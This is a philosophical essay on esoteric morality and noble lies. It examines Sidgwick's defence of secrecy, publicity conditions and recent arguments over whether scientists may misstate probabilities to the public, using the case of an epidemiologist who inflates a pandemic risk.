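An act affects other people's behaviour through example and advice, and this effect depends on who finds out about it. So a utilitarian has to treat publicity as one of the things that make an act better or worse. Sidgwick draws four conclusions, each of which the epidemiologist could apply to her 30%:

- It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. She says 30% and quietly advises a trusted colleague to say the same, but she does not publish an article urging epidemiologists to do it.
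- It may be right to teach openly to some people what it would be wrong to teach to others. She tells a class of senior government advisers that they may inflate a risk, and tells her undergraduates that they must not.
- It may be right to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do in front of the world. She says 30% when only her co-author knows that she believes 10%, though it would be wrong if the newspapers knew.
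- If she can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend even by private advice or example. She tells nobody, and if her best student asked whether to do such a thing, she would say no.

Sidgwick calls these conclusions paradoxical and agrees that the ordinary person rejects the idea that secrecy can make a bad act good. He also thinks this rejection is useful. Most of us are already inclined to hide our wrongdoing, and social disapproval can't restrain what nobody hears about, so it would be unwise to encourage concealment. He infers that both this idea and the doctrine of esoteric morality should be kept fairly secret. If that proves too difficult, he thinks common sense had better go on rejecting the doctrine. A utilitarian might even want most people to avoid utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are so vague that most people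 would get bad results from using it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* records that Bernard Williams charged Sidgwick with "Government House" utilitarianism, a morality fit for colonial rulers, and that Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have defended him.

It is odd that Sidgwick published this doctrine in a book that anyone could buy and that went through five editions in his lifetime. Perhaps he trusted the length and difficulty of the *Methods* to limit its readership. An epidemiologist who published an essay in favour of inflating risks in a good cause would be much more exposed, because a journalist could quote it the next time the epidemiologist gave a risk estimate.

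Sidgwick's argument also implies that a lie might be right even though it is best for other people to condemn it. He compares such cases to rebellion. Most people think that a rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, but also that governments should always resist rebels and punish the ringleaders of those who fail, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause. The punishment works only if the public thinks the rebels were wicked and not merely unlucky. By the same reasoning, the epidemiologist might be right to say 30%, and her national academy might be right to expel her for it, because otherwise scientists with worse judgement would follow her example. If she accepts Sidgwick's argument, she can't consistently object to being expelled.

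### The limits Sidgwick sets

Sidgwick surrounds the passage on secrecy with cautions that people who quote it often leave out. He says that cases in which an act is right merely because few people do it "must certainly be rare" for anyone who sincerely wants to promote the general happiness. He grants that, in society as it is, one person's lie might conceivably leave the general practice of truth-telling unharmed, but he thinks a really conscientious person could very seldom be sure enough of this to lie. The epidemiologist has to be confident of the four claims behind any noble lie about a probability and also that her colleagues are honest, and she can test very little of this in advance.

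He also counts the effect on the liar, since in most cases concealment would seriously damage her "habits of veracity". A scientist needs those habits for her research as well as her testimony. After she has told Parliament 30%, she has a reason to prefer models that give high figures, to defend 30% in her next paper and to be evasive when a colleague asks how she got it. After a few years she may no longer know what she thinks the probability is, but the argument for her lie assumed that she knew better than the public.

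Sidgwick's last caution concerns professions that have relaxed a moral rule for themselves while everyone else still condemns breaches of it. He concedes that it may sometimes be best to leave such an arrangement alone. But he thinks a permanent conflict of moral opinion does so much harm that an enlightened utilitarian will usually try to end it, either by defending the relaxation in public or by getting the profession to obey the ordinary rule. Sidgwick expects him to choose the ordinary rule in most cases, because such relaxations mostly turn out to serve the convenience of individuals rather than the interest of the community.

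This fits experts on catastrophe well, since they can gain interviews, grants and committee seats by giving a frightening number. The epidemiologist could test her motives by asking herself whether she would say 3% if that helped the public but cost her department its funding.

### Sidgwick's fellowship

Sidgwick had faced a similar question himself. His fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, required him to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's official statement of doctrine, and during the 1860s he stopped believing parts of it. According to a biography on survivalafterdeath.info, people did not usually take the obligation very seriously, so he could probably have stayed without causing scandal. He resigned in 1869. Trinity's *Henry Sidgwick* records that the college immediately elected him to a lectureship without a fellowship, and he went on teaching as before.

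The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes Sidgwick as later saying that he did much of the thinking behind the *Methods* while deciding whether to resign. In 1867 he sent a draft pamphlet on the subject to John Stuart Mill, the leading utilitarian of the time. Mill replied that nobody had yet worked out rationally and comprehensively what the exceptions to the duty of truth should be, and urged him to take on that larger question.

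In the pamphlet, published in 1870, Sidgwick called for more candour from preachers, arguing that they must be as sincere and exact as scientists to keep the respect of educated people. Such people, he wrote, accept authority only when it comes from the free agreement of independent thinkers, each of whom they believe reports his findings with "scrupulous veracity". The epidemiologist relies on this authority when she testifies, and if she falsely gave the probability as 30%, she would damage a reputation that all scientists share.

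The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Sidgwick came to think further open attacks on organised religion would not promote the general happiness, and that he stopped making them after 1870. He kept quiet for the public's good, on utilitarian grounds, but this did not require him to say anything false.

### What he told the clergy

Sidgwick's *Practical Ethics* (1909), a collection first published in 1898, includes a lecture on religious conformity that he gave in 1895. He told his audience that he was not an absolutist about truth. He would lie to a murderer pursuing a victim, to a burglar looking for the family silver and, on a doctor's orders, to an invalid. He could also imagine a high-minded thinker who saw most people as being like that invalid and needing hopes and terrors that have no rational basis. Such a thinker, he said, might conceivably have been right to support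 a false theology by systematic lying in Paraguay under the Jesuits, where a few educated men taught a docile population that believed whatever they said.

Sidgwick thought deceiving the public was hopeless in England, where everyone could read and anyone could print freely, because "The secret must leak out". The deceiver would weaken people's trust in each other and their habit of telling the truth, and would gain nothing. Sidgwick added that the better the deceiver's character, the worse the result, because the public would discover that the people most concerned about morality had been lying to it.

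Bok (2000), in *Henry Sidgwick's Practical Ethics*, admires the book's lucidity but finds paternalist premises behind its conclusions about deceit. The Paraguay example supports her reading, because Sidgwick rejects the lie for England on the grounds that it would fail there, and he does not object that grown men and women are nothing like invalids. His objection therefore depends on his prediction that the truth would leak out. That prediction was safe for a creed that sceptics attacked every day in print, but it is less safe for a single credence that one epidemiologist has told nobody, which could come out only through her notes, her emails or a careless remark.

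Sidgwick was strictest about priests. Some Anglican clergy believed that Jesus had two human parents, yet every Sunday they recited a creed that says he was born of a virgin. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, defended them in 1897. He argued that they were not dishonest if they told their bishop and the clergyman who first employed them what they believed, and let their congregations infer it from the general drift of their teaching. He also thought that they would help make the Church more liberal by staying in it.

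Sidgwick replied in his essay "Clerical Veracity" that the priest was telling a flat falsehood, and that explaining himself privately to the bishop only made the bishop an accomplice. To stop deceiving people, the priest had to tell them publicly and plainly what he believed. An epidemiologist who says on television that the probability is 30% is in the same position if she has privately told the committee's chairman that her actual estimate is 10%.

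Rashdall had hoped that congregations would in time learn to understand the words differently. Sidgwick agreed that meanings can change. Servants once lied when they told a visitor that their mistress was "not at home", but eventually everyone understood the phrase to mean that she was either out or not receiving visitors, so it was no longer a lie. But he insisted that the meaning has to change before a speaker can honestly use the words in the new sense. The epidemiologist therefore deceives people by saying "30%" unless the public already understands it as a scientist's way of saying "please take this seriously", in which case it would have no more force than those words.

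Sidgwick was more lenient about words written by someone else. He thought people may sign a document in a good cause even if they can accept some of its phrases only in an unusual sense, so long as ordinary usage allows that sense. They must refuse if it contains a statement of fact they think clearly false. By this standard, the epidemiologist could sign an open letter that calls the danger of a pandemic "serious", but not one that gives its probability as "at least 30%".

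Sidgwick seems to have been sincere in condemning the priests, although his view that the doctrine of useful secrecy should itself stay secret gives some reason for doubt. He had already published the doctrine, and he openly grants the case of Paraguay in the lecture. His theory also gives him ample reason to condemn the priests, because they spoke in public, broke a solemn pledge and belonged to a group whose members all reasoned the same way. It gives him much less reason to condemn an epidemiologist who misstates her credence once, has good evidence that her colleagues never would, and never tells anyone.

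## The demand for publicity and the defence of secrecy

Sidgwick's theory could permit an epidemiologist who thinks a severe pandemic has a 10% chance to tell Parliament 30% and keep the lie secret. Many philosophers would object because they believe a moral principle or policy must be one that people could declare to everyone it affects. This requirement, called the publicity condition, has several versions, which have different justifications and don't all condemn the same lies.

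### Versions of the condition

In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the agent is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. If a plan has to be kept secret because everyone would resist it, Kant thought, it must threaten everyone with injustice. He used this test to argue that rebellion is always wrong. People founding a state could not announce that they would overthrow the ruler whenever they saw fit, since he would then have no authority, but the ruler could announce that he would put rebels to death. Kant added that passing the test does not show that a policy is just, because a ruler with enough power can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway.

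The epidemiologist's maxim is roughly "triple the risk when Parliament would ignore the true figure". If she announced it, members would discount her figures and probably resent the maxim, so it fails Kant's publicity test.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines people agreeing on principles for their society before they know what place each of them will have in it. Because they are making an agreement, they assume that everyone will know the principles. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, points out that this publicity condition demands more than Rawls's separate condition of universality, which concerns only what would happen if everyone followed a principle. If every epidemiologist tripled her figures, the practice might do some good as long as no outsider knew, but outsiders who knew would divide by three. Rawls thought publicity a reasonable condition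 to impose and expected readers to judge it by the whole theory it belongs to. He did not claim that the meaning of "morality" requires it.

Bernard Gert made publicity part of the definition of morality. In *Morality* (1998) he describes morality as an informal public system that applies to all rational people. On his account, everyone whose conduct can be judged by the system understands it and knows what it forbids, requires and allows. In support, he says that hardly anyone denies that a person who adopts a morality must propose it for everyone else. Kurt Baier had been blunter, calling esoteric morality "a contradiction in terms".

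Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) accepts the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching, for guiding behaviour and people's reactions to it, and for justifying one's behaviour to others. The rule "Experts may inflate a risk when the public is complacent" would be poorly suited to teaching, because pupils would mainly learn from it when to disbelieve experts.

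These conditions apply to rules, so they do not rule out secret acts, such as the lie that Sidgwick's voter tells about his ballot. For example, police forces can announce that they use unmarked cars without saying which ones.

In her book *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposed a test for individual lies. The liar must ask whether her justification would convince a public of reasonable people, some of whom take the point of view of those she deceives. Bok thinks consulting one's conscience or colleagues is not enough, because liars tend to overrate their own motives and overlook the harm they do, and their colleagues often share the bias. The test doesn't require announcing the lie beforehand, so someone who lies to a murderer to protect a fugitive can pass. Bok is stricter about governments, arguing that officials in a democracy may use only deceptive practices that citizens can debate and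 consent to in advance.

Suppose the epidemiologist puts her case to a gathering of this kind that includes members of Parliament. They would ask why she didn't tell them that a 10% probability sounds low but still makes the stockpile worth twice what it costs. She would need to show that she had tried this, or had very good reason to think it would fail.

### Government House

Bernard Williams's phrase "Government House utilitarianism" alludes to the residence of British colonial governors and suggests officials who live by one morality and teach another to the people they rule. The phrase combines several complaints, which apply to experts to different degrees.

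The officials are elitist because they assume they know better than their subjects what is right. An epidemiologist knows more about viruses than a member of Parliament, so it isn't elitist of her to expect him to rely on her estimate, but it is elitist if she also decides for him how much a 10% risk should matter.

The officials are also manipulative. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), take this to be the core of the charge. They picture the administrators discussing their plans with each other and with the imperial government, but never with the people affected. Such men will tend to persuade themselves that what suits the empire is best for everyone, and nobody is in a position to correct them. The same could happen to a group of scientists who agree privately on the figure the public ought to hear.

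Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives a reason to object to secrecy even if the administrators are kind. As Eggleston explains it, one person dominates another if she has power over his affairs and nothing forces her to use it in his interest, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. By this standard, an expert who may secretly choose the public's beliefs dominates the public even when she tells the truth. Eggleston doubts that republicans can rule out secrecy altogether, since it might sometimes serve people's common interests, and Pettit would accept some domination if that reduced the total.

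Williams's remaining complaint concerns utilitarians themselves. A utilitarian may try to be deeply honest because she thinks the world goes better if people are. But an honest person doesn't regard her honesty as a device for producing good results, as the utilitarian does, and Williams doubted that anyone could hold both attitudes together. The epidemiologist has this difficulty even before she tells a lie. Parliament trusts her because she seems to care about getting the number right for its own sake, but on her theory she should care about it only as far as it does good. Williams also argued that if utilitarianism had no effect on how anyone thinks, it would no longer deserve the name.

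### The defence of secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept nearly everything that Williams finds objectionable. They endorse Sidgwick's conclusions, including that the doctrine itself should perhaps stay secret. They also spell out an assumption behind those conclusions, that some people know better than others what is right, or can learn it better, so different people may need different moral instructions.

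They give an example for each of Sidgwick's four degrees of secrecy:

- A consequentialist thinks that well-off people should give the poor everything they can spare. If she says so publicly, most people will give nothing and some will become cynical about ethics, whereas many would give 10% of their income if she asked for that. So she advocates 10%, gives more herself, and tells the truth to a friend who she knows could live up to it.
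- An anti-terrorism officer teaches a few chosen subordinates to break prisoners psychologically in extreme cases, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
- A soldier deserts, for which the penalty is life imprisonment. He has two small children, and only one or two trustworthy people know. The general gives him duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed.
- A surgeon could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation and use his organs to save four others, and nobody would ever suspect her.

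De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the surgeon would be right to kill the patient if she could be certain of perfect secrecy and of never being tempted to do it again in a riskier case. In real life no surgeon can know this, so they think we should say, even in private advice, that doctors must never consider it. The epidemiologist is much more like a real surgeon than the imaginary one, because she can only guess how Parliament will respond and whether her secret will get out.

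Some defenders of secrecy answer Rawls and Gert by saying that a definition can't settle a moral question. It makes sense to ask whether an act is right when it does good only if it stays secret, and defining morality as public leaves that question unanswered. These defenders still require moral judgements to apply to everyone alike. A general who acts in secret must agree that anyone else in his position may do the same, so long as "his position" includes being able to keep the act secret.

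They also list reasons for openness, which they think decide most cases. Societies run better on trust and a shared moral code, critics can catch mistakes, elites readily justify their own privileges, and children have to learn morality in public. Their last reason is that a lie may harm people who never discover it. Suppose a woman wants her friends' honest opinions of her work, but they flatter her and she never finds out. Her life has gone worse if, as some utilitarians think, people's lives go well when they get what they want, though not if all that matters is how she feels. Most people want officials and doctors to tell them the truth, so on that view the epidemiologist's lie would harm them even if nobody ever exposed it.

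### Right acts that deserve blame

Much of the defence depends on separating whether an act is right from whether people should praise the person who did it. For a consequentialist, praising and blaming are themselves acts with consequences. De Lazari-Radek and Singer consider a man whom they have taught never to lie, because they feared he would misjudge the exceptions. He then refuses to lie even to save an innocent person's life. His refusal has terrible results, but they may still have good reason not to blame him, since he followed the rule they gave him.

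The separation also works in the other direction, as in Sidgwick's comparison with rebels. In their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that someone who rightly breaks a good rule in secret, but is exposed by bad luck, should sometimes meet with public hostility. In their 2010 paper, they even say it is good if readers feel strongly that something is wrong with its conclusion.

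Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, replies that this wrongly separates whether an act is wrong from whether blame for it is appropriate. People usually think that blame is appropriate because of what someone did, regardless of what good the blaming will do. If the public would be right to feel indignant at the epidemiologist, most of us would say it is because she acted wrongly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer grant that the best public rules should guide people's decisions, and that it is hard to see what good could come of blaming anyone for following the best decision procedure. Hooker sees no remaining reason to deny that those rules also determine what is wrong.

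They do try to keep one link, between wrongdoing and the reproaches of conscience. Hooker imagines lying paralysed on his deathbed and realising that most of what he did fell short of the best he could have done. Blaming himself would only make his last days more miserable, so a consistent utilitarian must say he shouldn't.

This exchange shows that an epidemiologist would have to believe that she acted rightly, that the public would be right to condemn her, and that her guilt is useful or useless depending on its effects. These beliefs are consistent, but few people could live with them, and a reader who cannot believe them has a reason to side with Hooker.

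Hooker allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster, which is awkward for his own position. De Lazari-Radek and Singer show why by imagining a world with one genius and a million people who can follow only the simplest rules. Soldiers there must stay at their posts until ordered to retreat, because they would run at the first shot if they could use their own judgement. The genius correctly sees that resistance is useless and escapes. When a television crew asks him why he left, telling the truth may ruin the rule that protects the country, so he has to lie to prevent a disaster. Hooker answers that rule-utilitarians are looking for a morality for people of broadly similar intelligence. That reply is fair, and it applies here because Parliament and the epidemiologist differ mostly in what they have read, and she can share what she has learned.

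The disaster exception also helps her less than it seems to. Suppose her lie would raise the chance that Parliament buys the stockpile from 20% to 60%, and the chance of a pandemic is 10%. There is then a 4% chance that a pandemic comes and the stockpile is there only because she lied. In the other 96% of cases, she would have deceived Parliament without averting anything. A consequentialist can still multiply 4% by a very large number of lives, but someone who thinks lying is wrong except to prevent a disaster has to decide whether a 4% chance of preventing one is enough.

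### Theories that people ought not to believe

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people ought to believe some other theory instead. Utilitarianism might be self-effacing because, as Sidgwick argued, most people would get its calculations wrong. Parfit thinks this would not refute utilitarianism, since a theory can be true even if it would be bad for people to believe it.

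Williams argued that people are better off not believing utilitarianism, whether or not it is true. If it is true, believing it will probably reduce happiness, and if it is false, they should not believe a falsehood. Eggleston uses Parfit's distinction to show that the meaning of "better" changes from "better for happiness" in the first case to "better supported by the truth" in the second.

Eggleston then attacks the publicity condition in its weakest form, which rejects a theory only if it could require an act that would leave nobody believing it. He thinks the condition begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts acts that spread or suppress a moral theory from judgement by their consequences. He also thinks that almost every theory fails it. A theory that requires people to avert disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice, for example, would require them to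 avert one even if the only way to do so would also make everyone stop believing the theory. Even Kant's ethics fails the condition, because someone could have to either tell a lie or do something that would make all rational beings give up Kant's ethics. The only theories that satisfy the condition are those that put preserving belief in the theory above every other duty, including the duty not to kill.

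This is a good argument against requiring publicity in every conceivable situation. Eggleston admits that his situations are unlikely to arise and says he only needs them to be possible. The epidemiologist has to show much more, since she wants to deceive an actual Parliament about an actual pandemic. Someone could accept every step of Eggleston's argument and still think secrecy about public risks is wrong in any case we are likely to meet.

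Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, also rejects most of the usual objections to secrecy. He counts a theory as esoteric if it is true but gives some people reasons not to believe it and rely on it when they decide what to do. A theory isn't esoteric just because its followers use simple rules to save time, as most do, since they could look up the justification whenever they liked. He agrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer that definitions don't settle the question, and he doesn't think people have an absolute duty never to hide evidence from others.

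His own objection concerns knowledge. Any moral theory benefits and burdens people once they act on it. To justify the theory, its supporters must show that those burdens are acceptable, and the best evidence of how heavy a burden is comes from the person who bears it. Outsiders can't fully judge by imagination what it is like to lose a home or to live under constant suspicion, so the supporters have to ask those who bear the burdens. People can be wrong about their own burdens. Cholbi mentions Scrooge, who finds ordinary decency too demanding and never notices what he demands of his clerk. But their testimony counts until someone gives a reason to set it aside.

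A defender of secrecy might consult people about their burdens and still hide the theory from them. Cholbi replies that people may be willing to bear a burden because they find the rest of the theory convincing, so those who consult them on one part have little excuse for ignoring them on the others. This argument is weaker than the previous one, since knowing how much a burden hurts doesn't make someone a good judge of abstract principles. Cholbi also answers Eggleston by imagining a council whose members all accept a theory but agree that some of them will stop using it to make decisions in order to avoid a disaster, much as a constitution can allow for its own partial suspension. The example covers cases in which people set the theory aside but still believe it, but it doesn't address Eggleston's hardest cases, in which they must stop believing it.

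### Caplan's suspicion

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give away most of what they don't need. When the economist Bryan Caplan debated him decades later, Singer proposed roughly 10% of income and did not explain the change. Caplan guessed that Singer still held the demanding view and was hiding it because it put people off. A reader then sent Caplan the 2010 paper, whose first example is a consequentialist who advocates 10% while believing that people should give far more. After that, Caplan was almost certain that his guess was right.

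When the podcaster Joe Walker put the point to Singer, he agreed that promoting 10% would be a case of esoteric morality if it raised more money, which he called a factual assumption. He said he would answer honestly if anyone asked why they shouldn't give 20% or 40%. But he said he had not endorsed the 10% figure for some years. His book *The Life You Can Save* recommends a sliding scale that rises to a third of income for the highest earners, and he thinks the very rich should give more than that. He also said he was relying on Walker not to put this part of the interview at the start of the programme.

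Caplan is about half right. Asking people to give 10% is a request, and Singer could sincerely make it while thinking they ought to give more. He would misstate his view only if he said that 10% is all morality requires. He also hasn't kept his reasoning secret, since he published it and then explained it on a podcast.

But Singer can't remove the suspicion by answering it. Suppose a listener thinks his private view is equally likely to be demanding or moderate, and he tells her it is moderate. If she thinks there is an even chance that he would hide a demanding view, she should still give a one in three chance that he holds one. She can believe him if he says his view is demanding, because he would have no reason to pretend to hold an unpopular opinion. For the same reason, de Lazari-Radek and Singer are probably sincere about the surgeon.

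An expert known to approve of inflating risks is in the same position. People can believe her when she says a risk is low, but they will doubt her when she says it is high, which is when she most needs them to listen. Promising to exaggerate only when the stakes are extreme doesn't help, since a catastrophe is such a case.

### Hiding a theory and misstating a number

A utilitarian can hide her theory without saying anything false, by teaching children not to lie or steal and leaving out why she thinks these rules are good. The children can work out utilitarianism for themselves later, as Singer's more curious listeners do. But the epidemiologist has to assert a falsehood. A member of Parliament can't work out her 10% estimate by thinking hard, because it depends on data and models that he doesn't have.

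The arguments from definition do not apply to her number, because "The chance is 10%" is not a moral rule and so nobody can say that morality requires it to be public. If those arguments apply at all, they apply to the rule that permits her to misstate the number. Eggleston's argument gives her little help for a similar reason. He shows that a true moral theory might require people to hide that theory, but she is hiding a probability.

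Parfit's distinction fits her case well. The evidence may support a probability of 10%, while it would be more useful for Parliament to believe 30%. This makes her position coherent, but it doesn't show that she is justified in lying to produce that belief.

Cholbi's argument is stronger when applied to probabilities. The public has no special knowledge of how likely a pandemic is, and Cholbi would not claim otherwise. But a decision about a stockpile, a school closure or an evacuation depends on both the probability and how much people mind each outcome. A parent who would lose her job if the schools closed knows better than any epidemiologist how bad that would be for her. An expert who says 30% to get the schools closed takes the decision away from that parent, as the volcanologist did from the wine grower, and overrules her on the part of the question she understands better.

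### Announcing the rule in advance

Suppose Parliament passes a law allowing experts, in an emergency, to state up to three times their real probability of a catastrophe. If every expert always tripled the figure, listeners would divide by three and the law would change nothing. Tripling would also be impossible for probabilities above one third, since an expert who believed 40% would have to say 120%.

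The law might still have an effect if only some experts used it. Suppose half of the experts who say 30% believe it, and the other half believe 10% and have tripled it. A listener who knows this should settle on 20%, which is 10 points higher than the exaggerators believe and 10 points lower than the honest experts believe. If Parliament acts at 15%, the exaggerators get their stockpile even though everyone has read the law. If it acts only at 25%, the honest experts don't get a stockpile they would have got without the law.

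A deception can still work when the public knows about the policy behind it. Unmarked police cars are a better example of this than misstated probabilities, because drivers who suspect that any car could be a police car slow down around all of them, as the policy intends. When experts are known to misstate probabilities, listeners give less weight to all their figures, including the true ones.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as an emergency. If experts could decide this privately, people would always have reason to doubt their figures. If the government had to declare it publicly, people would trust the figures in quiet years and doubt them as soon as the emergency began.

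People may not discount this carefully, as Sidgwick's example of the jury suggests, and then the experts gain more than the arithmetic implies. But to defend the law, the experts would then have to tell the public that people will fail to correct for exaggeration even when warned, and Bok's reasonable people are unlikely to agree to that.

Members of Parliament might have a reason to vote for the law if they knew that they ignore 10% risks and regret it later. They would be asking the experts to frighten them, much as a smoker asks a friend to hide his cigarettes, and they would have consented in advance, as Bok requires in a democracy. But they could get the same result by passing a law requiring the government to buy the stockpile whenever the experts' figure is above 5%, and the epidemiologist could then honestly tell them 10%.

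## Arguments that scientists may tell the public falsehoods

Sidgwick and his defenders justify secret lies by the good they do. Some recent philosophers of science instead defend falsehoods by arguing that people who hear them may end up better informed than people who hear the truth. Telling falsehoods for this reason is a form of epistemic paternalism, which means managing what people hear, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. Courts practise it when they keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury that might give them too much weight. Philosophers commonly accept that epistemic paternalism can be justified in principle, but they are much less willing to accept scientists knowingly telling the public falsehoods.

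Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer wrote in 2014 that honesty is intrinsic to science. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist who criticised the American health official Anthony Fauci for playing down the value of masks, wrote that scientists should not tell any lies, even noble ones. Samuel Director allows exceptions in principle but thinks public health officials should almost always tell the truth.

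### How people learn from scientists they never meet

Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He starts from the way ordinary people come to believe what a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells them. They can't check its models, and often it tells them only that scientists agree on something. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out the two premises that he thinks take them from "scientists agree on this" to "this is true":

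- The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of why scientists assert a claim is that it met their standards of evidence.
- The epistemological premise is that if a claim meets those standards, I should accept it too.

John separates these premises because people can reject one and keep the other, though he doesn't suppose that anyone recites them. Climate sceptics usually accept scientific standards but think politics or money explains what the IPCC says. Astrologers may apply the standards of astrology faithfully, but most of us don't think that meeting those standards is a reason to believe a claim.

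If this is how people learn from science, they don't depend on the speaker's sincerity. Suppose a panel of twelve epidemiologists settles on a 10% chance of a severe pandemic within five years, and its spokeswoman privately thinks the chance is 25%. John would say that she should announce 10%, even if she has good reasons for her own estimate, such as data that no reviewer has seen.

John is right about the spokeswoman, but his argument does not extend to the epidemiologist. The spokeswoman's statement that the panel puts the chance at 10% is true, and she would lie only if she presented the figure as her own. More importantly, the panel's figure deserves trust because the panel's procedures produced it, whereas no procedure produced the 30% that the epidemiologist wants to tell Parliament. If members infer from the epidemiologist's statement that 30% met scientific standards, she will have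 misled them, even though they reasoned as John says they should.

### How openness can breed distrust

John's case against openness rests on what he calls the public's false philosophy of science. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (2024), in discussing his argument, explains that people may believe, for example, that science delivers certainty, or that scientists who revise a result must have done bad work. They may also think that a good scientist drops a theory as soon as the evidence turns against it, but new theories often need stubborn defenders until there is enough evidence to test them. Someone with these beliefs may rightly trust climate science, but if he sees how climate scientists actually work, he may conclude that they are frauds.

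Other people are ready to help him reach that conclusion. John cites Climategate, the 2009 scandal in which sceptics used climate researchers' stolen emails to discredit their findings. He grants that openness might eventually teach the public a better philosophy of science and make its trust more robust. But in the short run openness could delay action on climate change, and he sees no guarantee that the later benefit would be worth the delay.

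John makes a similar argument about honesty, by which he means the norm that scientists should report their uncertainties. Under this norm, a panel that thinks the evidence supports any probability from 5% to 20% should say so. John replies that officials and voters want clear answers, and may take a hedged one as a sign of incompetence or a reason to do nothing. He accepts honesty as the default, but he thinks institutions should aim to be effective, which means getting people to accept the claims that it is in their interest to believe. A claim more precise than the evidence allows could do this, and it would then "well-lead" its hearers instead of misleading them.

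A panel that said "10%" when it meant "5% to 20%" would be well-leading in this sense, and its figure would still be within the range the evidence supports. John's argument is a weaker defence of saying 30%. He also proposes that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". If that is the spoken counterpart of wishful thinking, it means asserting something because one wants the effects of people believing it. The epidemiologist would then be engaging in it, since she says 30% because she wants Parliament to buy a stockpile.

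### Experts who distrust the public

John's paper reminded Moore (2018) of a survey published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1961. The survey suggested that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this, and others thought treatment was futile. Moore concludes that experts' distrust of ordinary people matters at least as much as ordinary people's distrust of experts.

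A doctor who never tells his patients the truth never finds out whether they would take it as badly as he fears. Similarly, scientists who hide their disagreements don't learn whether the public could cope with hearing about them, and they keep the public from learning that good scientists disagree.

Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, counts John as an epistemic paternalist and rejects his position. Kelsall traces experts' obligations to trust, with good reason, because a scientist who asks for our trust invites us to stop checking what she says. If she then takes advantage of this to give us a false figure, she wrongs us in a way that a thermometer we rely on never could, even if the figure does us good.

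Figdor objects that John has misdescribed how science communication works. Most people get their science from journalists, and she argues that an account of a practice's norms is inadequate if it doesn't fit what the main practitioners reliably do. This objection isn't decisive, because journalists and scientific panels have different jobs, and journalists may need strict rules because they report on institutions that are not fully truthful.

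Figdor's other, more fundamental objection is that John needs to state a third premise, which he only assumes, that people give scientific institutions priority over everyone else who wants to be believed. The IPCC competes for belief with companies, campaign groups and Fox News. Someone could accept that the IPCC follows its standards, and that the standards are good, and still defer to one of its rivals. One reason to trust scientists over these rivals is that they don't choose their figures for effect.

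John's argument also relies heavily on institutions. In 1991 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that peer review and replication aren't enough to guard against fraud, and that science also needs individual scientists to behave ethically. If Hardwig is right, John can't excuse individual scientists from honesty on the ground that institutions will keep their claims sound.

John's worry about openness still has some merit. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so the best way to increase trust at present may be to lie. The paper proposes solving this problem by teaching people that science is fallible. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* reports more mixed evidence on the effects of stating uncertainty.

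### Falsehoods that teach

*Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre 2025) is the most careful defence of scientists telling the public falsehoods. Lepoutre agrees with John that dishonesty can sometimes inform people, but he thinks John did not explain how a falsehood could teach anything, when scientists may use one, or whether doing so is compatible with autonomy and democracy.

Lepoutre defines an intentional falsehood as a representation that the speaker knows to be inaccurate and chooses even though she could readily give an accurate or less inaccurate one. Without the last condition, almost everything scientists say would count as a falsehood, because every scientific model leaves something out. A picture can be a falsehood, and a speaker can imply a falsehood without asserting it. Lepoutre defends non-transparent falsehoods, which are those whose falsity the speaker hides from the audience.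 Hardly anyone would object if a scientist admitted the inaccuracy by first saying "this is a gross simplification".

He describes three ways in which a falsehood can teach: simplification, exaggeration and familiarity. For example, a simplified map might give the whole earth a single colour each year, based on its average temperature. The map is wrong about most regions, some of which have cooled, but it makes the overall warming easier to see. Exaggeration enlarges the feature that the audience needs to notice. Familiarity means putting information in a form that people already know, such as a story or a metaphor. The greenhouse metaphor helps people understand that the atmosphere traps heat, though it leaves out the oceans and makes the process seem faster than it is.

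Lepoutre's main example of exaggeration is masking disagreement. Suppose eleven members of a panel expect the sea to rise by about 60 centimetres and the twelfth expects 120. The twelfth agrees to keep quiet, perhaps because he accepts that his colleagues' estimate meets a high standard of evidence, and the panel announces that "it is the panel's position" that the sea will rise by about 60 centimetres. The statement is true, but the panel wants people to think that its members agree more than they do. If people take any disagreement as a sign of bad science, this false belief may lead them to a more important true one, that the estimate is strongly supported.

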